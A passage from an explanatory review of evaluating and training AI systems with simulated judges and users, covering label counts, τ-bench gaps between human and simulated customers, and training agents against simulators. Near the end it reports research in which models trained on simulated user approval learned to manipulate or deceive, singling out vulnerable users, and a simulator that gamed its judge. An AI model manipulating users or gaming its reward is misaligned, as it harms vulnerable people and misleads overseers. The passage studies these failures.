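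Testing both simulators on the same comparisons is much cheaper. Only the comparisons that one simulator gets right and the other gets wrong can separate them. If these make up a share d of the total, and the difference in agreement is δ, the number needed is

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

| Comparisons that only one simulator gets right | Human labels needed to detect five points |
|---|---|
| 44% (unrelated mistakes) | 1,400 |
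| 20% | 620 |
| 10% | 310 |

Even if the two simulators' mistakes are unrelated, pairing cuts the total from 2,800 labels to 1,400, because each label is used to check both simulators. Detecting a one-point difference still takes nearly 16,000 labels if d is 20%.

Pairing also helps when comparing policies. If policies A and B beat a baseline 65% and 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that B would beat A about 55.7% of the time. Human annotators could detect this difference in about 600 direct comparisons, instead of 2,800 comparisons with the baseline. During training, distinguishing a 55% win rate over the starting policy from an even split takes about 780 comparisons, so five such checks would take 3,900 and cost about $1,200 at AlpacaFarm's price.

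For the same number of ratings, rating each pair once gives a more precise win rate than having several people judge the same pair. Suppose the share of people who prefer the new policy averages 0.5 across pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.245, as in the earlier calculation from the 2024 simulator's repeat rate. Three ratings on each of 1,000 pairs then give a standard error of 1.1 points, while single ratings on 3,000 pairs give 0.9. But only repeated ratings can measure how often people agree, which determines the highest accuracy a simulator could reach. Two ratings on each of 400 pairs would estimate that agreement with a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a sensible design collects repeated ratings on a few hundred pairs and single ratings on the others.

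The number of people matters as well as the number of labels. Dubois and colleagues report a human panel of 16 people in one place and 13 in another. If 16 people share 805 comparisons, each judges about 50. Judgements by the same person are likely to be correlated, and even a correlation of 0.02 would make the 805 comparisons only as informative as about 400 independent ones. Buying more labels from the same people would help less than recruiting more people and giving each of them fewer comparisons.

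An overall win rate can also hide differences between groups of raters. If 60% of users are beginners who prefer the new policy 70% of the time, and the rest are experts who prefer it 40% of the time, the overall win rate is 58%. A simulator that predicted 58% for everyone would pass a check that ignored the groups. Stratifying, which means recruiting beginners and experts in fixed proportions, reduces the variance of the overall estimate by only about 9% here, but it ensures that there are enough of both to compare. Within each group, detecting a five-point difference between two independent samples still takes 1,400 comparisons per sample. Four groups would need about 11,000 in total, so the experimenter needs to decide in advance which groups matter most.

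## Simulated users in conversations and agent tests

A simulated user writes the messages that a person, such as a customer or a student, would send throughout a conversation, whereas a simulated judge reads two finished responses and picks one. The simulated user decides what to reveal and when, reacts to mistakes, ends the conversation and sometimes rates the result.

A wrong verdict from a judge spoils one label, but a wrong message from a simulated user changes everything that follows it. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, write the probability of a conversation as a product over its turns:

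P(conversation) = product over turns of P(user's message | conversation so far) × P(system's reply | conversation so far)

Each message becomes part of "the conversation so far" for all later turns. If a simulated user does something no person would do in 5% of its turns, independently each time, a conversation with eight user turns has a 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, chance of containing at least one such message.

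### How τ-bench works

The best-studied example is τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024. It tests agents, which are language models that can use software tools, on 115 customer service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent has access to a database and must follow a policy. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see, such as to return an air purifier.

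When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database is in the one correct final state and that the agent's messages contain any information the customer had to obtain. The agent scores 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The score does not depend directly on how the customer behaved.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how differently a person and a model can play the same customer. In a task about an air purifier, the human participant took eight turns and GPT-4o took three. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if the customer had it, an order number. The participant typed only the name and postcode, and wasn't sure when the agent later asked which order it was. GPT-4o answered the first request in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. It then confirmed the item, the order and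 the refund method in a single message.

### Testing the agent with people

For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then grouped the tasks by the agent's success rate (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%) and took three from each group. Each participant played the customer in four of these 18 tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

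The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants. With simulated customers, the average across the six groups is 50% by design, so the two totals look close. But large errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it managed only 39.0% with people. The researchers summarise such errors with the expected calibration error:

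ECE = sum over difficulty groups of (share of human attempts in the group) × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated users|

For US participants it was 15.1 percentage points. Some of this is probably chance, because the same five runs were used both to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time, which will make the simulator seem to have underrated it. This kind of chance doesn't explain differences between groups of participants well, because all the groups drew on the same 18 tasks.

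| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two US dialects remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The difference reached 19 points among people aged 55 and over, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success did not differ significantly between countries. A company that tested its agent only with a simulated customer would get a single success rate, which would not show that the agent served some customers much worse than others.

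The agent's measured success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could easily mistake a gap of that size for an improvement in the agent.

In a larger comparison, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 tasks, in three separate batches, and had 31 simulators play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one of them.

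The simulators made the agent's job easier by being more cooperative and giving more information at the start. They also wrote much more uniformly than people. GPT-4o is typical:

| Share of the customer's turns that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| contain three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

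When the agent made a mistake, people were more inclined to complain or to repeat themselves bluntly, while simulators often apologised and suggested something else. (The researchers counted these reactions by matching words across all turns, so the counts include some turns that followed no mistake.)

To compare simulators, they gave each feature a score:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller of the two values) / (sum of the two values)

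For politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48. The overall index, which runs from 0 to 100, combines four measures of behaviour, each an average of such scores, with a measure of calibration and one of agreement with people's ratings. People compared with other people scored 92.7 on this index, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

The behavioural part of the index compares averages over all customers, so a simulator could score perfectly and still be less varied than people. If 15% of customers say "please" in every message and the rest never do, a simulator whose customers each say it in 15% of their messages would match the average.

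Telling a model to behave more like a person has had limited success. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues got somewhat better results with a narrower instruction to be less polite, which improved calibration for the groups that the simulator had matched worst.

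The human results also have a weakness, because the participants were acting as customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Some of these failures are realistic, since real customers are often vague or confused. But a participant may fail the task by misreading the instructions and ordering the wrong colour, whereas a real shopper usually knows which colour they want. An agent might therefore do better with real customers than with these participants.

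### Rating the agent and relying on it

A simulated user can also fill in the satisfaction survey. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations that their participants had rated. It scored the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale for how human-like the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

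τ-bench's automatic check did not match people's opinions well either. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that it passed. Customers can't see the database, so they may have missed real errors. The check also fails an agent that solves the problem in a way its designers did not anticipate.

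*SimulatorArena* (2025), by Yao Dou and colleagues, reported better results for simulated users. It collected 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on mathematics or on writing a document, along with their ratings of the assistant. Simulators given a profile of each user's background and writing style had the highest rank correlation with people's ratings, about 0.7. This is compatible with the generous ratings on τ-bench, because rank correlation measures only the order of ratings, not their size.

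The same distinction between the order and the size of effects appears in a study of reliance, people's willingness to act on an AI's answer without checking it. In an earlier experiment called Rel-A.I., people saw the beginning of an answer, worded with more or less confidence, and said whether they would use the answer or look it up themselves. The experiment covered five subject areas and three levels of confidence. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, put the same 90 questions to open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

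Several models hardly responded to how confidently an answer was worded. On college mathematics, people relied on confident answers 90.1% of the time and on hesitant ones 14.6% of the time, while Phi-3.5-mini's rates were 94.8% and 83.3%. Qwen2.5-0.5B always looked the answer up.

Wang and Hu also tried larger models, this time using the probability each model assigned to each choice, averaged over both orders of the options. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the 15 conditions in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but its reliance rates were off by an average of 30.9 points, compared with 22.5 for the smaller Mistral Small.

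Neither model predicted well how reliance varies between subjects. Qwen's average error on these differences was 19.6 points, and Mistral Small's was 8.3. Assuming no difference between subjects would give an error of 4.6, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would give about 3.5. They had only the published averages and had to reconstruct which phrase went with which question, but these limitations alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

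### Whether a more capable model makes a more realistic user

The argument for building a judge from a larger model is that human preferences are complex. This argument does not easily apply to simulated users, because people are recognisable in conversation in large part by being brief, forgetful and unclear, and developers train assistants not to be.

*Flipping the Dialogue*, an earlier paper led by Tarek Naous, found that better assistants did not make better simulated users. Zhou and colleagues got a similar result when they compared their index with each model's Chatbot Arena rating. Realism rose reliably with capability only among OpenAI's GPT models, and even there GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher (72.1) than the larger GPT-4o (71.2).

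In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on continuing real conversations. Each model saw some of a person's earlier messages and wrote the person's next chat message or Reddit comment. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compared the model's version with the person's and rated from 1 to 7 which was more likely to be real. GPT-5 and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model scored little better than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their replies tended to be long and heavily hedged, like an assistant's.

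Training made more difference than size. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on real replies, then used reinforcement learning to reward replies that a judge found hard to tell from the real one. If s is the judge's rating, with 7 meaning that the model's reply looked more genuine, the reward is

(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

An even split (s = 4) earns 0.5, and the maximum is 0.67. The researchers added this cap because in early trials the model learned to write replies that the judge rated more human than the real ones.

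The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real reply from each pair. Participants chose the trained model's reply 57% of the time in chat and 50% on Reddit, so they could not reliably tell it from the real one. They did not judge GPT-5 or the 397-billion-parameter model, so the finding that size barely helps comes from the AI judge alone. In most comparisons, that judge was at least as good as people at finding the real reply, which makes the finding more credible.

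Yet Naous, Boutilier and colleagues found that a larger judge can be much better for training. They trained a small assistant with reinforcement learning, using one model to play the user and another to judge each of the assistant's replies. Afterwards, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the assistant's responses to new tasks against a checklist. Before training, the assistant met 28.8% of the requirements.

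| Simulated user (Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters) | Judge with 3 billion parameters | Judge with 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to play a user | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Trained on real conversations | 34.8% | 41.1% |

The larger judge added six or seven points, and the more realistic user added one or two. But the test probably understates the value of a realistic user, because the assistant wrote only one response to each task. The test therefore could not measure whether the assistant had learned to ask good questions or recover from a misunderstanding.

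Both findings can hold because judging replies and simulating a user require different abilities. A judge has to detect problems such as a reply that ignored half the request, and stronger models detect more of them. A simulated user has to write like someone who may not have noticed the problem. Wang and colleagues relied on this difference when they trained the small model to be a convincing user with ratings from the 397-billion-parameter model, which was unconvincing in that role.

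Naous and colleagues prompted three sizes of Gemma 3 to play users and rate the assistant. They compared the models' ratings with people's ratings in SimulatorArena, and the models' wording with real users' messages to ChatGPT. Across the three sizes, the ability to rate like people and the ability to write like people moved in opposite directions.

| Prompted Gemma 3 model | Correlation with people's ratings | Similarity to people's wording (1 = identical statistics) |
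|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 27 billion | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Training on real conversations raised the largest model's similarity from 0.51 to 0.85 and the smallest one's from 0.59 to 0.76. It also improved the ratings. The trained 4-billion-parameter model's correlation was 0.38, higher than that of the prompted model nearly seven times its size. With this small model's own ratings as the reward and no separate judge, the assistant met 41.4% of the requirements, which is as good as the result with the 14-billion-parameter judge and took less than half the computation. But Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the example ratings that the small model learned from and graded the assistant, so the reward and the grades may reflect some of the same preferences.

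Models trained to imitate people can also fail badly when asked to play a role. Zhou and colleagues tested four such models, and the best scored 67.2 on their index, below most of the general-purpose models they highlight. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

### Obedience to the script

A simulated customer that starts acting as the agent breaks the rules of the test, no matter how its messages sound. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures how well simulated users follow such rules. It uses an extended version of τ-bench that has 375 tasks and adds banking and telephone support. The customer is instructed, for example, to wait for the agent to ask before giving information and never to invent facts.

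For each task, a language model turned these instructions into pass-or-fail criteria, 5.7 on average. A conversation counts as faithful only if the simulated user passes all of them. A simulator that passed each criterion 97% of the time, independently, would therefore be faithful in only about 84% of conversations.

Seven models played the customer, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer. In 24.4% of the agent's successes, the customer had broken a rule. In one telephone-support conversation, the customer said it was turning off Airplane Mode but never did, and the agent still passed.

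The most common fault was giving information too early, as when a customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to ask for. This happened in 480 cases and lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average. Customers strayed from their goal in only 134 cases, but this lowered the success rate by 52 points. A developer who looked only at success rates would therefore notice customers straying from their goal but miss the more common fault. On the telephone-support tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini simulated the customer, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful in 47% of conversations and GPT-4.1 mini in 74%.

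More capable models did not always follow instructions more faithfully. Gemma-31B was faithful in 84.5% of conversations at about 2 cents each, compared with 77.8% at about 18 cents each for Sonnet 4.6.

These scores are somewhat doubtful because one model both wrote the criteria and graded the conversations. For telephone support, Jain and Sandhu could check directly whether the customer had carried out the required actions on the phone. They found 54 conversations with a missing action, and the grader had passed 23 of them on every criterion.

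Obedience and human-likeness sometimes require the same behavior. For example, revealing every detail at the start breaks the rules, and people do it less often than simulators do. But the two goals conflict when a real person would lose patience, misremember an order number or give up. Jain and Sandhu would give a poor score to a simulator that did these things as often as people do, and a good score to one that never did them, even though it would leave out much of what makes customer service hard.

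Whether simulated customers should stick to the task or behave like real people depends on the experiment. A fair comparison of two agents needs customers who stick to the task, because an agent should not lose a point when the customer strays from it. To predict how an agent will do with the public, a researcher needs customers who make the same mistakes as real people, and as often. The researcher could keep the comparison fair by writing these mistakes into the script and checking that the simulator follows it, but the rates would have to come from real conversations.

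### Training against simulated users

Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning in conversation with simulated users, and any unrealistic habit of those users can affect what the agent learns. Suppose a task depends on one detail, such as which of two orders the customer means. The agent gets a reward of 1 for success and loses 0.15 for asking a question, because the developer doesn't want it to pester people. If it asks, it always succeeds and gets 0.85, but if it doesn't, it succeeds only when the customer volunteers the detail.

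| | Customer volunteers the detail | Reward for asking | Reward for not asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-cooperative simulator | 90% of the time | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| People | 30% of the time | 0.85 | 0.30 |

An agent trained with the simulator learns not to ask, and then fails with 70% of real customers.

Jain and Sandhu found signs that the conditions for this exist. In successful conversations, when the customer gave information too early, the agent made on average 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the agent did in conversations that earned a reward, so it would strengthen these shortcuts, though Jain and Sandhu did not train an agent to confirm this.

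If the reward is the simulated user's approval, the agent may also learn to win approval dishonestly. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on positive feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly.

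A developer could miss this. If 2% of users are vulnerable and manipulation raises their approval by 50 percentage points, average approval rises by one point, and a random sample of 100 conversations would contain only about two with vulnerable users. But training compares responses within similar conversations, so it strongly rewards manipulation in those conversations, where the advantage is the full 50 points.

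Filtering the training data with an AI judge, or mixing in safety training, helped in some experiments and backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. Naous and colleagues describe a later attempt by Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in which a judge scores every turn of the conversation so that training also discourages deception. The experimenters in the 2024 study decided how gullible their simulated users were, so the results show that a model can learn to find and exploit gullible users, but not how many real people would respond the same way.

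An agent may also do well only with the simulator that trained it. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with a mathematics tutor that should guide students towards an answer without giving it away. The simulated student records which pieces of knowledge it has mastered and has settings for traits such as attention and perseverance. It chooses an action, such as attempting a step or asking for help, before writing a message. A reward model scores each finished lesson on eight qualities, including accuracy and emotional support.

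They tested the tutor with their own simulated student and with two from other research groups:

| Simulated student | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL's own | 79.6 | 92.9 | 13.3 |
| MathDial's | 82.3 | 93.3 | 11.0 |
| SocraticLM's | 78.6 | 93.5 | 14.9 |

The tutor improved about as much with students it had not trained with, which is good evidence that it did not just learn the quirks of one simulator. But the reward model that guided training probably also graded the lessons with all three students, because the scores with PEARL's own student match those from its reward model in another of the paper's experiments. Scores from a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also improved greatly, from 69.1 to 84.2. Experienced teachers compared lessons without knowing which tutor had given them, and they preferred the trained tutor to the original 66% of the time, counting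 ties as half.

Reinforcement learning also made the lessons longer, which might have driven real students away. Before the researchers added a penalty for long lessons, the average lesson grew from about 7 rounds to nearly 17, and the reward model's scores went up. The penalty brought lessons back to about 7 rounds without lowering the average score. The teachers' votes are the only human judgements of the tutor, and no real students took lessons from it, so the experiments do not show whether anyone would learn more mathematics.
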